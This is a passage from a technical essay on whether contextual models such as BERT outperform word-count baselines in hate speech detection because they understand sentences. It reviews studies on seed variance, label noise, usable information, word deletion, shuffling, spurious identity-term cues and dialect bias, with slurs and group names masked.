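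McNemar's test treats the two trained models as fixed, but retraining BERT with a different random seed gives a slightly different model. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports that over 1,000 training runs of BERT on a paraphrase recognition task, the test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, and 2.24 points for the larger version of BERT. If runs on the Qian data vary as much, the 1.5-point gap there is less than two standard deviations, and a single unlucky run could have removed most of it. Averaging over several runs would largely remove this uncertainty.

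### Equal scores with different errors

Outcome 2 in the table also shows why a share explained can mislead. The scores are one point apart, yet the models disagree on 210 of the 1,000 posts. TF-IDF gets 99% as many posts right as BERT, but it gets only 700 (86%) of the 810 posts that BERT classifies correctly.

*Detecting Online Hate Speech Using Context Aware Models* (Gao and Huang, 2017) reports a similar result. Gao and Huang labelled all 1,528 comments in ten Fox News discussion threads and found 435 of them hateful. They trained a logistic regression on counts of words and short runs of characters, with extra features from two word lists, and a bidirectional LSTM with attention, which gives some words more weight than others. The best versions of the two models had almost the same F1, 0.542 for the logistic regression and 0.548 for the LSTM.

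The logistic regression found 51.6% of the hateful comments and the network 49.9%. Gao and Huang then combined the models by taking the higher of their two scores for each comment, which in effect flags any comment that either model flags. This found 67.8% of the hateful comments. From these three figures we can work out the overlap:

| Hateful comments | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
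| Both models caught | 34% | 147 |
| Only logistic regression caught | 18% | 78 |
| Only the network caught | 16% | 70 |
| Neither caught | 32% | 140 |

Half of the hateful comments that at least one model caught were missed by the other. The false alarms overlapped even less. By the same kind of calculation, the logistic regression wrongly flagged about 170 comments and the network about 135, with only about 50 in common.

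Gao and Huang examined the hateful comments that only one of the two models detected. The logistic regression detected an abbreviation that insulted a protest movement and a deliberately misspelled insult for feminists, presumably because it counted sequences of characters. The network detected "[GROUP] Love being victims", in which no single word is hateful, and a long comment that was hateful in only two passages. These are a few chosen examples, so we can't infer from them how often each kind of difference occurred. The four-word comment also doesn't prove that the network used sentence context, since a word counter would flag it too if "[GROUP]" and "victims" had high enough weights.

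The two models also had different inputs. The best logistic regression and the best network both used the comment and the article's headline, but only the regression used the commenter's username. Some of the disagreement may come from usernames, a few of which contained insults.

Disagreement between two models is weak evidence that one of them understands sentences. *Challenges for Toxic Comment Classification* (van Aken et al., 2018) measured how closely the predictions of different classifiers correlate. For threats in Wikipedia comments, the correlation between a logistic regression on characters and a recurrent network with attention was only 0.67, although their F1 scores were similar (0.74 and 0.71). But two logistic regressions, one on words and one on characters, disagreed almost as much, with a correlation of 0.69. On the hateful class of the Davidson tweets, the logistic regression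 and the network agreed much more, with a correlation of 0.88.

Models that differ only in their random seed can label the same post differently. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained a relative of BERT 40 times to detect toxic text, changing only the seed, and kept the 35 versions that were about as accurate as a published reference model. On HateXplain, two versions gave different labels to 8.4% of posts on average, and the 35 versions did not all agree on 31.9% of posts. If TF-IDF and BERT differed on about 8% of posts, we would therefore have little reason to attribute the difference to sentence context. A proper comparison would check whether TF-IDF differs from BERT more than BERT models trained with different seeds differ from each other.

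Models with similar accuracy can also make different kinds of errors, which a moderator would notice. *CoGate-LSTM* (2025) reports that a logistic regression missed 433 toxic comments and wrongly flagged 1,598 harmless ones, while XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, missed 1,715 and wrongly flagged only 81. Their accuracies are less than one point apart.

### Better knowledge of single words

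A contextual model can beat TF-IDF without using sentence context, because its pretraining covers words that are missing from the training posts, such as synonyms, rare slurs and unusual spellings. Each post that BERT classifies correctly only because its pretraining covered such a word widens the gap between the two scores.

The experiments by Qian and colleagues give some idea of the size of this effect. They trained two neural networks on their Gab posts, starting each once with random word vectors and once with word2vec vectors, which are similar to GloVe vectors and come from pretraining on news text.

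| Model | F1 on Gab, random vectors | F1 on Gab, pretrained vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 87.5 | 89.6 |
| Recurrent network | 87.6 | 89.3 |

The best TF-IDF classifier, an SVM, scored 88.6. Both networks could use word order with or without the pretrained vectors, but they beat TF-IDF only with them. The vectors improved the networks' scores by about 2 points, which is as large as BERT's lead over TF-IDF on the Gab data in the CRUSH results. A gap of this size can therefore arise without any advance in handling context. This doesn't prove that BERT's lead on Gab comes from word knowledge, because better word vectors also make it easier for a network to learn how words combine.

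Pretrained vectors don't always help this much, as the GloVe detectors in Malik and colleagues' comparison showed. The baseline can even have the advantage in word knowledge if it counts character sequences and the network reads only whole words.

Better word knowledge could certainly improve detection. Van Aken and colleagues found rare or unknown words in 43% of the hateful Davidson tweets that a combination of their classifiers missed. Only 18% of the missed tweets contained no common hate word or swear word. Their classifiers date from before BERT, so current models probably recognise more of the rare words. To separate the effect of word knowledge from that of word order, researchers need baselines that have pretrained word knowledge but no access to word order.

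### Wrong and disputed labels

Word knowledge can make the gap between the two scores larger than the benefit of sentence context. Label noise, meaning wrong or inconsistent labels, can make the gap smaller, because even a model that understood every post perfectly would lose points wherever the official label is wrong.

Suppose a dataset has two classes and a fraction e of its test labels is wrong at random. A model whose true accuracy is a then has a measured accuracy of

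a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If a random 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 90% and a model that is right 80% of the time scores 74%, so the true gap of 20 points shrinks to 16. In general, random noise multiplies the gap by 1 − 2e, where e is the fraction of labels that are wrong.

This limits how much random label noise the Qian data can contain. BERT's accuracy there is 91.4%, so apart from sampling error, no more than about 8.6% of the labels can be wrong at random. Even at that maximum, the true gap would be only 1.8 points instead of 1.5. HateXplain could contain much more noise, since BERT's accuracy there is 68%. Agreement among its annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Mathew and colleagues say this is much higher than in other hate speech datasets. They left out the 919 posts on which all three annotators chose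 different labels, but a two-to-one vote still counts the same as a unanimous one.

Labelling errors that follow a pattern could distort the gap more than random ones. Davidson and colleagues suspected that some of their annotators had skimmed for bad words. Suppose 50 of 1,000 test posts quote a slur to protest against it, and the annotators labelled all 50 hateful. A word counter that flags them gains 5 points of accuracy, and a model that correctly doesn't flag them loses 5, so the measured gap is 10 points smaller than it should be. But a contextual model trained on labels with the same fault might well flag the protest posts too. The small gap would then reflect a real similarity between the models, caused by the annotators' errors.

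It is hard to say how common such labels are. Van Aken and colleagues reread their classifiers' errors and questioned the labels of 9% of the missed hateful tweets and 10% of the false alarms in the Davidson data. For Wikipedia comments, the figures were 23% and 53%. These counts cover only the classifiers' errors, so they exclude posts on which the classifier and the annotators made the same mistake.

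### What a small gap says about the benchmark and the model

When the baseline gap is small, a model that uses only word counts scores nearly as well as the contextual model, so a high score on that benchmark is poor evidence that a model understands sentences. This holds whatever the reason for the gap, as long as the sample is large enough to measure it.

The gap between the two scores doesn't show how the contextual model reaches its decisions. A similar question came up earlier in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). Classifiers given only the hypothesis did surprisingly well, and some people concluded that models given both sentences must be ignoring the premise. A TF-IDF baseline also leaves out part of the input, in this case word order. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*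 (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) points out that a baseline of this kind is a different model from the one given the full input, and that it shows only that part of the input predicts the label.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether RoBERTa uses the context in examples that a simple baseline gets right. They edited the context of 600 such examples so that a different label became correct. RoBERTa, trained on the original data, gave the new correct label in 75% to 90% of cases for seven of the eight kinds of edit, and in 42% for the eighth. A classifier that counted runs of up to four words did so in 16% of cases on one dataset and 24% on the other. The comparison is somewhat biased against this classifier, because the examples were chosen partly on the basis of its correct answers to the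 originals. RoBERTa's results are still good evidence that it used the context, even though its training data offered an easier way to get a high score.

This doesn't mean that contextual models can generally be trusted to do so. Elazar and colleagues replaced one part of the input with the matching part of another example and checked whether the prediction changed. Across ten datasets, the models' reliance on only part of the input varied with the task and the data. GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, became less sensitive to such replacements and more accurate as the researchers put more examples in its prompt.

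In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT 100 times on the same inference data, and all 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary benchmark. They then tested each version on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. The two sentences contain the same words and differ only in word order. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

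## Experiments that keep only some of the words

BERT's lead over TF-IDF may come from word knowledge as well as sentence context. Several research groups therefore kept the kind of model fixed while they deleted, replaced or shuffled words in its input, and measured how the predictions changed.

### Usable information

*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2022) measures how many bits of information about the label a given family of models can extract from a text. That amount can be less than the text contains. For example, encrypting every tweet would in principle preserve its information, but BERT could no longer use it.

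The measurement takes two training runs. One model gets empty texts, so it can learn only how common each label is. The other gets the real texts. For each model, the uncertainty is the average of −log₂ p over held-out posts, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct label. Then

usable information = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty without the text, also called the label entropy, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty with it. Strictly speaking, both are the lowest values that any model in the family could reach, and the trained models only approximate them. The version for a single post x with correct label y is

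information(x → y) = log₂ p(y | x) − log₂ p(y)

Take two invented posts from a collection in which half the posts are hateful:

| Post | Correct label | p without text | p with text | Information in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "[GROUP] are vermin" | hateful | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| "[GROUP] are not vermin" | harmless | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.32 |

The second value is negative because the text made the model's prediction worse. The average is 0.26 bits. The first formula also gives 0.26 bits, since the label entropy is 1 bit and the uncertainty with the text is (0.15 + 1.32) / 2 = 0.74 bits.

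If we delete every word except "vermin" and train again, the two posts become identical, so the model cannot do better than 0.5 on both. With only the offensive word left, the usable information in this example drops to zero.

Usable information is zero bits for a model that guesses from the label frequencies, so it doesn't need the separate correction for guessing that accuracy did. But it falls when a model becomes overconfident. On SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference, usable information was at its lowest after ten passes through the training data, though accuracy had declined only slightly. The number of bits therefore depends partly on when training stops.

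### Fifty words from the Davidson tweets

Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the full text of the Davidson tweets contained 0.724 bits of information usable by BERT. They then deleted everything except 50 potentially offensive words. The remaining words contained 0.490 bits, or 68% of the original amount.

Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, count 1,430 hateful and 19,190 offensive tweets among the 24,783 in the public dataset, which leaves 4,163 that are neither. These proportions give a label entropy of 0.96 bits. By the figures above, the full text therefore removes about three quarters of the uncertainty about the label, and the 50 words remove about half.

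Of the 0.96 bits, separating harmless tweets from all the others accounts for 0.65, and separating hateful tweets from merely offensive ones accounts for the other 0.30. The 50 words could therefore supply all of their 0.490 bits through the first distinction, without helping to tell hateful tweets from offensive ones. The full text supplies 0.724 bits, which is more than 0.65, so it must help at least a little with the second distinction. The published totals don't show how much information the words supply for each distinction, although the second matters most for hate speech detection.

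The list makes this a real possibility. Besides racial and homophobic [SLUR]s, it includes insults for women, the word "porn" and eight forms of one general swear word, so the result is about offensive vocabulary in general. The list counts singulars, plurals and variant spellings separately, so it contains fewer than 50 distinct terms.

Ethayarajh and colleagues chose the words by hand after a quick look at the dataset, which probably makes the 68% higher than it would be for a list written without seeing the tweets. But an automatic search for the 50 most predictive words might well have found a better list. Without a control list of 50 inoffensive words that are about as common, we don't know how much of the result is due to the words being offensive and how much to their being frequent and well chosen. The figure could also be unusual because Davidson and colleagues collected the tweets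 by searching for listed terms.

The missing 0.234 bits may reflect lost vocabulary as well as lost sentence context. Deleting everything outside the list removes word order and grammar, but it also removes group names, unlisted slurs and words that reveal the topic. A TF-IDF classifier could use all of those words.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also checked whether the offensive words were predictive only because they indicate a negative tone. They gave BERT a positive, neutral or negative label from a standard sentiment tool, then measured how much information the words added. The words still contributed 0.482 of their 0.490 bits, so tone explains almost none of their value, at least as measured by a tool with only three categories.

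### Deleting one word at a time

The 50-word experiment shows how much information the words carry, but not whether BERT relies on them when it has the whole tweet. A second analysis by Ethayarajh and colleagues comes closer to showing this. They kept the BERT model trained on full tweets, deleted one word from every tweet of a given class that contained it, and measured how much the probability of the correct label fell.

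For hateful tweets, the five words with the largest effect were all [SLUR]s. Deleting them lowered the log-probability of the correct label by 3.3 to 3.8 bits on average, which is equivalent to reducing its probability to between about a tenth and a fourteenth of what it was. So BERT relies heavily on these words in the tweets that contain them. The logistic regression that Davidson and colleagues built behaved similarly. The tweets it rated most likely to be hateful tended to contain several [SLUR]s, and some of the hateful tweets it missed had none of the terms most strongly associated with hate.

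Variants of a racial [SLUR] that African American speakers commonly use among themselves were among the strongest signs of the "offensive" class instead of the hateful one. BERT had thus learned to distinguish two forms of nearly the same word rather than flag anything that resembles a slur. But it had also learned to count ordinary in-group speech as offensive, because the annotators had labeled it that way. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as support for earlier findings that hate speech datasets are biased against African American English.

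For harmless tweets, deleting "lame" caused a loss of 4.4 bits, while deleting the next word on the list, "clothes", caused a loss of only 0.6. An outlier like that may be based on very few tweets, so the exact ranking of words may not be reliable.

A large effect from deleting a slur also doesn't prove that BERT ignores the rest of the sentence. A person who understood "get out, you [SLUR]" would be less sure that it was hateful if the slur were deleted. To find out whether BERT uses context, researchers would have to keep the slur and change the words around it.

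### When profanity counts as enough

*Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) repeated the measurement on the Davidson tweets with DistilGPT2, a compact version of GPT-2. The full text contained 0.649 bits of usable information, and a hand-picked set of offensive words contained 0.563 bits, or 87% of that. This is only partly independent confirmation, because both papers used the same dataset and Ethayarajh worked on both.

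The percentage may be higher only because a weaker model gets less out of the rest of the sentence, so it doesn't show that the tweets depend more on profanity than the BERT experiment suggested. The absolute numbers aren't directly comparable either, because Zhang and colleagues had the model write out the label and averaged over the word fragments in it.

Their main contribution is a set of ten tests that turn questions about a dataset into inequalities. Each test compares an amount of usable information with a small tolerance, ε. These are four of them, applied to profanity:

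| Test | It passes if |
|---|---|
| Applicability | the profanity alone gives more than ε bits |
| Exclusivity | the rest of the text alone gives less than ε bits |
| Sufficiency | the full text adds less than ε bits to the profanity |
| Necessity | the full text adds more than ε bits to the rest of the text |

In their view, profanity should help identify hate speech but should not be enough on its own. A good hate speech dataset should therefore pass both the applicability test and an insufficiency test, which is the reverse of the sufficiency test.

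For the Davidson tweets, the full text adds roughly 0.649 − 0.563 = 0.086 bits of information beyond what the profanity provides. The claim "profanity is not enough" therefore passes at the tolerance of 0.01 that Zhang and colleagues normally use, but fails at 0.1, a stricter setting they consider reasonable for anyone who wants to make sure that no single feature dominates.

Whether a dataset passes therefore depends on a threshold with no natural value. At 0.01 bits, a dataset passes even if profanity holds more than 98% of the usable information. The result also depends on the model. With BERT, 0.234 bits lay outside the word list, so the dataset would pass comfortably at either threshold if we ignore the difference in how the two papers count bits. The percentage of information held by the words is more useful than a pass or a fail, as long as the model is named too.

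An exclusive feature need not be sufficient when the label depends on a combination of words, although Zhang and colleagues also write that it must be. Take four equally common posts: "[GROUP] are vermin", "[GROUP] are human" and the negation of each. As before, "not" does not predict the label by itself. If the feature is the choice between "vermin" and "human", the rest of the text does not predict the label alone, so the feature passes as exclusive. But it is not sufficient, because the label also depends on whether "not" is present. The sufficiency test handles this case correctly, so it is the better test for sentence context.

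Profanity was less dominant in one other dataset. It contains about 42,000 comparisons in which people chose the less harmful of two chatbot replies. Using a list of 1,383 profane words, Zhang and colleagues found that profanity helped predict the choice but was not enough on its own, at a tolerance of 0.01. However, judging chatbot replies is a rather different task from labelling tweets.

### Replacing swear words

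Harris and colleagues trained one BERT model on the Davidson tweets and another on the Founta tweets, and applied both to tweets that were probably in African American English. They automatically replaced swear words in about 6,000 of these tweets with milder words of similar meaning, without changing the models.

| BERT trained on | Predicted label | Original tweets | After replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
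| Davidson | offensive | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Davidson | hateful | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Founta | abusive | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| Founta | hateful | 27.9% | 5.5% |

The largest relative change is in the last row, where four fifths of the "hateful" predictions disappeared. The tweets had no hate speech labels, so the figures are shares of tweets flagged, not error rates. But Harris and colleagues think very few of the tweets were hateful. If they are right, most of the "hateful" predictions were false alarms caused by swear words.

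However, the models still flagged many of the tweets after the words were replaced. The Davidson model called 66% of the edited tweets offensive or hateful, compared with 29% of the full sample of 50,000 tweets. This was partly because the replacement was imperfect. In a hand check of 50 tweets, 78% had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. Even if all of the other 22% stayed flagged, they could account for only a third of the remaining flags. Some replacements, such as "butt", were also still slightly rude.

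The models must therefore have been reacting to other cues too. Harris and colleagues found that none of four grammatical features typical of African American English made much difference. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) found that, apart from words on the hate lexicon, the inputs that mattered most when a classifier got Davidson tweets wrong were the full stop, "you", the @ sign, "the", the colon and "&". *Thesis Distillation* (2023) also concludes that pretraining gives BERT a syntactic bias that affects its hate speech detection. The last two findings suggest that when BERT isn't relying on slurs, it may be relying on something even less relevant, and they aren't evidence that it understands the sentences.

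Some predictions got worse after the replacement. The Davidson model changed its label for 108 tweets from "offensive" to "hateful", including one that now read "Too many people got relationship or man problems!" Nothing in that sentence seems hateful. Editing text can affect a classifier's predictions in unpredictable ways, so not every change in a prediction shows what the deleted word contributed.

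### Hiding group names during training

Identity terms seem to matter much less to the score than slurs do. Ramponi and Tonelli (2022), in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, trained BERT on data from four platforms. They found the 200 words and word fragments most strongly associated with hate across the platforms, and two annotators picked out the neutral identity terms among them. They then replaced these terms with a single placeholder in the training posts but left the test posts unchanged.

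The table shows macro-F1 and the false alarm rate, which is how often BERT wrongly flagged harmless posts that contain an identity term. Each number is the average of three runs on test posts from the same platform as the training data.

| Platform | Macro-F1, ordinary training | Macro-F1, terms hidden | False alarms, ordinary training | False alarms, terms hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 75.8 | 76.4 | 11.3% | 7.5% |
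| Twitter (Founta) | 68.8 | 66.7 | 11.0% | 5.4% |
| Gab | 71.3 | 69.7 | 31.4% | 13.6% |
| Stormfront | 78.3 | 76.4 | 15.7% | 9.9% |

Hiding the terms lowered macro-F1 by at most about 2 points and cut false alarms by a third to just over half. On Reddit, macro-F1 even rose slightly. *Exploring Hate Speech Detection with HateXplain and BERT* (2022) similarly reports that masking group names during training on HateXplain slightly increased accuracy and reduced bias. BERT had evidently been using the names, since hiding them cut false alarms so much, but its score hardly depended on them.

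Ramponi and Tonelli also hid words with no obvious connection to hate, such as "people" and "country". This lowered macro-F1 by at most 1.3 points and did not reliably reduce false alarms. They left slurs and swear words in place throughout, so the experiment doesn't measure how well BERT would do without them.

Removing words tends to understate how much a model normally uses them, because it measures only what the rest of the post can't replace. Without [GROUP] in "[GROUP] are vermin", BERT can still learn from "vermin", so performance may drop only slightly even if BERT normally relies on [GROUP]. Keeping only certain words has the opposite bias, because it credits them with information that the rest of the post also contains. An experiment that did both with the same list of slurs would show much more than either alone.

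Results from classifiers limited to offensive words are scarcer. *Duluth at SemEval-2019 Task 6* (2020) describes three systems for detecting offensive tweets, not specifically hateful ones, in the 2019 OffensEval contest. The best system beat two logistic regressions. The paper ranks that system's features by how much more often they occur in offensive tweets than in others. The top feature, an insult for women, appeared in 61 offensive training tweets and no inoffensive ones.

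### Shuffling the words

Shuffling keeps every word but destroys the order, so it is the most direct way to separate word cues from sentence structure. Ethayarajh and colleagues shuffled the words in SNLI but do not report doing so for the Davidson tweets. On SNLI, shuffling reduced BERT's average information per example from 1.19 to 1.13 bits for pairs in which the first sentence implies the second, from 1.31 to 1.22 for contradictions, and from 1.06 to 0.98 for neutral pairs. The shuffled text kept between 92% and 95% of the information, even though the task seems to require knowing who did what to whom.

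In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) shuffled the words in the input to BERT classifiers that had been trained on normal sentences. On many tasks from GLUE, a popular set of language understanding tests, 75% to 90% of the correct predictions stayed the same. They concluded that many of these tasks don't require a model to understand what a sentence means.

A pretrained model can often guess the original order of shuffled words. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) tested this with GPT-2 on sequences of seven words or word fragments. 83% of the time, GPT-2 rated the true order as the most likely of the 5,040 possible orders. Given "vermin", "are" and "[GROUP]", a model can work out what the writer probably said. TF-IDF cannot do this, so a contextual model such as BERT is not equivalent to a bag-of-words model, even when it reads shuffled text.

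Careless shuffling can also leave some of the order intact. BERT-type models split rare words into fragments. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) point out in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* that earlier studies shuffled the words before splitting them, so the fragments of each word stayed in order. In hate speech data, that would leave many unusual spellings of slurs readable.

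Finally, word order may matter in only a minority of sentences. *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order* (2022) found that the words alone usually reveal which noun is the subject, because living things are more likely to act than to be acted on. But when the order contradicted that expectation, as it would in "the meal ate the guest", BERT's internal representations followed the order. Shuffling the words would reduce such a model's average accuracy only slightly, even though the model used word order correctly where it was needed.

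The same could be true of hate speech. Few posts resemble "racists are not vermin, [GROUP] are", so a model that classifies all such posts correctly could still score almost the same on shuffled text. Shuffling the Davidson tweets would still show roughly how much of the 0.234 bits outside the word list comes from other words and how much from word order.

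## When a word is fair evidence and when it is a shortcut

BERT relies heavily on certain words when it labels a post hateful. This is a fault only if those words are poor evidence of hate, and researchers disagree about whether a single word should ever count as evidence.

### Should any single word predict the label?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues take the strictest position in *Competency Problems* (2021). They argue that no single word should carry any information about the label in a language-understanding task. If half the posts in a dataset are hateful, half the posts containing any given word should be hateful too. In their example, most film reviews that contain "amazing" are positive, but a competent reader still checks the rest of the sentence for negation or sarcasm.

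They also model how a dataset comes to break this rule. Suppose collectors discard a harmless post containing a certain word with probability r and draw another instead. The share of hateful posts among those with the word then rises from 1/2 to 1 / (2 − r). If collectors discard half of the harmless posts that name a group, two thirds of the remaining posts that name it are hateful. Collecting more posts in the same way doesn't correct the imbalance, because r stays the same.

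To find such words, Gardner and colleagues use a standard test. For a word that occurs in n posts, of which a share p is hateful,

z = (p − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n)

With a vocabulary of 28,000 words and the test's strict significance level, a word fails when its z is above about 5. A word that appears in 100 posts would fail if more than 75% of them were hateful, and one that appears in 10,000 posts would fail if more than 52.5% were. In a large dataset, most of the common words would probably fail.

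They accept that "amazing" helps anyone who only wants to sort reviews accurately, but they object to treating the resulting score as a sign of understanding. By their argument, a platform has little reason to ignore [SLUR]s, but researchers have a reason to distrust a benchmark where [SLUR]s are enough to score well.

Eisenstein (2022) objects in *Informativeness and Invariance* that a correlation between a word and a label doesn't show whether the word affects the label. If reviewers happen to like pizza, "pizza" and "amazing" both predict a positive review. But changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" leaves the review positive, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" does not. Conversely, the word "not" may predict nothing by itself, yet adding it to "[GROUP] are vermin" reverses the label. Eisenstein concludes that we can't identify the harmful correlations from statistics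 alone and need to know something about the task.

Removing all single-word correlations wouldn't force a model to understand sentences. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives a training set in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word is equally common in both classes, but a model can memorise the pairs and then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Balancing the pairs as well would prevent this, but the model could still memorise longer combinations, and balancing every combination would leave it nothing to learn.

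Schwartz and Stanovsky also think some correlations are worth keeping. Writers leave a lot unsaid, so readers need a default meaning. If a post consists of a single [SLUR], "hateful" seems a sensible default. When there isn't enough context, they would rather have a model abstain or respond with a question, which in content moderation could mean passing the post to a person.

### Necessary words and sufficient words

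Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, offer the most useful distinction for hate speech. They define two probabilities, given here for a word and the label "hateful":

- **Necessity:** take hateful posts that contain the word and replace it with other words that fit. Necessity is the probability that the correct label changes.
- **Sufficiency:** take harmless posts without the word and put it in. Sufficiency is the probability that the correct label becomes "hateful".

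They call a word more spurious the less sufficient it is for the label. A spurious word can be irrelevant, meaning its necessity is also low, or it can be necessary but not enough on its own. A good model should ignore irrelevant words but has to use necessary ones.

Their experiments are on natural language inference. The table below applies their definitions to hate speech, and its entries are judgements rather than measurements.

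| Word | Necessary? | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| Slur | Sometimes. "[SLUR] moved in next door" becomes harmless with a neutral name, but "[SLUR] are vermin" does not. | Often, but not in a quotation, a protest or friendly in-group use |
| Identity term | Usually, because hate speech needs a group as its target | No |
| Swear word | Rarely for "hateful", often for "offensive" | Not for "hateful", often for "offensive" |
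| Topic word, such as "football" | No | No |

Gardner and colleagues would want all four words to be uncorrelated with the label. That seems right for "football" but too strict for the [SLUR]. The identity term is harder to judge. Without it, a model can't distinguish "[GROUP] are vermin" from "rats are vermin", but a model that relies on it will flag people for saying who they are.

The distinction also determines how to test a model. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes two kinds of test. Invariance tests change something irrelevant and check that the prediction stays the same. Sensitivity tests make the smallest change that reverses the correct label. Replacing "football" with "tennis" is an invariance test. Replacing [GROUP] with "rats" should change the prediction, so it can't show whether the model relies on [GROUP] too much. To test that, we have to keep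 [GROUP] and change the rest of the sentence.

However, changing the rest of the text brings in new difficulties, so a low score on a specially built test may come partly from unfamiliar sentences. Joshi and colleagues tested RoBERTa-large on pairs of sentences that share most of their words, but where the first does not imply the second. It classified 93.6% of such pairs correctly in the ordinary benchmark and 56.2% in HANS, a test set with rarer grammatical constructions. The misleading cue, the shared words, was the same in both.

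### Measuring necessity and sufficiency in BERT

Both probabilities can also describe a classifier, if we compute them from its predictions instead of the correct labels. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) did this for six BERT models in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*. They trained the models on the Davidson tweets, the Founta tweets and a Reddit dataset by Vidgen and colleagues, once to detect the label "hateful" and once to detect the broader label "abusive".

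For the post "I hate [GROUP]", they measured the necessity of [GROUP] by blanking it out, alone or with other words, and having a language model fill the gaps, which might give "I hate surprises". Necessity is roughly how often the classifier then stops flagging the post. They measured sufficiency by keeping [GROUP] and replacing other words, which might give "I met two [GROUP]". Sufficiency is roughly how often the classifier still flags the post. They aimed for about 100 altered versions per word and gave more weight to versions in which fewer words could account for the result.

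The language model that filled the gaps had extra training on harmless posts only. Otherwise it might have completed a sentence about [GROUP] with something hateful, and the classifier would have been right to flag it.

Balkır and colleagues applied the method to openly hateful test sentences about women and about Muslims. They then checked how often each classifier wrongly flagged neutral or positive sentences about the same groups, such as "I love [GROUP]".

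| BERT trained on | Women: sufficiency | Women: false alarms | Muslims: sufficiency | Muslims: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, hateful | 0.21 | 2% | 0.74 | 78% |
| Davidson, abusive | 0.43 | 31% | 0.41 | 22% |
| Founta, hateful | 0.29 | 2% | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta, abusive | 0.34 | 2% | 0.82 | 78% |
| Vidgen, hateful | 0.71 | 36% | 0.88 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abusive | 0.64 | 42% | 0.88 | 96% |

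The false alarm rate is 2% where sufficiency is below 0.35 and at least 78% where it is above 0.72. This close match is not very surprising, because keeping [GROUP] and filling in harmless text produces sentences much like the ones in the false alarm test. Each rate comes from only about 45 short, handwritten sentences. Still, for five of the six classifiers, a term for Muslims was nearly enough to get a sentence flagged, which is a shortcut by any of the definitions above.

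Low necessity for identity terms goes with a different error, which is flagging insults that aren't aimed at people. The Founta model trained on abuse had the lowest necessity for these terms (0.54 for women and 0.65 for Muslims), and it flagged 37% of sentences that insulted objects, such as vegetables. The Vidgen model trained on hate had the highest (0.96 and 0.97) and flagged none of those sentences. It evidently required a group as the target, as the definition of hate speech does, but little else.

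An ordinary importance score would not distinguish these two faults. SHAP, a popular method that gives each word one score, gave terms for Muslims almost the same importance in the two "abusive" models trained on Founta and Davidson (0.39 and 0.37). Yet the Founta model wrongly flagged 78% of the friendly or neutral sentences, while the Davidson model wrongly flagged 22%.

### False alarms on identity terms and dialect

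A group's own members are among the people most likely to mention it without hatred, so these errors tend to silence the people that hate speech detection is supposed to protect. Dialect causes a similar problem. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa-large on the Founta tweets, after merging the hateful and abusive ones into a "toxic" class. The model wrongly flagged as toxic 16.8% of the non-toxic tweets that were probably in African American English.

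Zhou and colleagues also ran the model on 12,000 tweets by users who had stated their race, following an approach Sap and colleagues used in 2019. It flagged 12.6% of the tweets by African American users and 7.2% of those by white users. The tweets had no toxicity labels, so reading the difference as bias requires assuming that both groups write toxic tweets equally often, an assumption they state explicitly.

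Some of the bias comes from the training labels. Zhou and colleagues took the African American English tweets labelled toxic and had GPT-3 rewrite them in the variety of English associated with white Americans. If a classifier found the rewritten tweet harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels, and the researchers agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 changes. Training on the new labels lowered a model's false alarm rate on the dialect from 16.8% to 12.7% and its F1 for the toxic class from 92.3 to 91.6. The small drop in F1 may not be real, because the test labels presumably have the same bias as the old training labels.

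Correcting labels for dialect did not remove the bias around identity terms. In *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024) filled each of 333 sentence templates with seven group names in turn and compared the hatefulness scores. All five detectors they tested gave higher scores to sentences about gay people, Black people and Muslims than to the same sentences about women or disabled people. The effect was largest in ToxDect, which Zhou and colleagues had built to reduce bias. Its scores for sentences about Black people averaged 33.9 percentage points above the median for the same template.

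The same bias makes a detector miss hate against other groups. ToxDect detected 96% of hateful test posts written by GPT-3.5 against Black people, but only 25% of those against women. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, a 2024 safety classifier built on Meta's Llama models, detected 98% of the posts against Black people and 83% of those against women.

### Training BERT to rely less on identity terms

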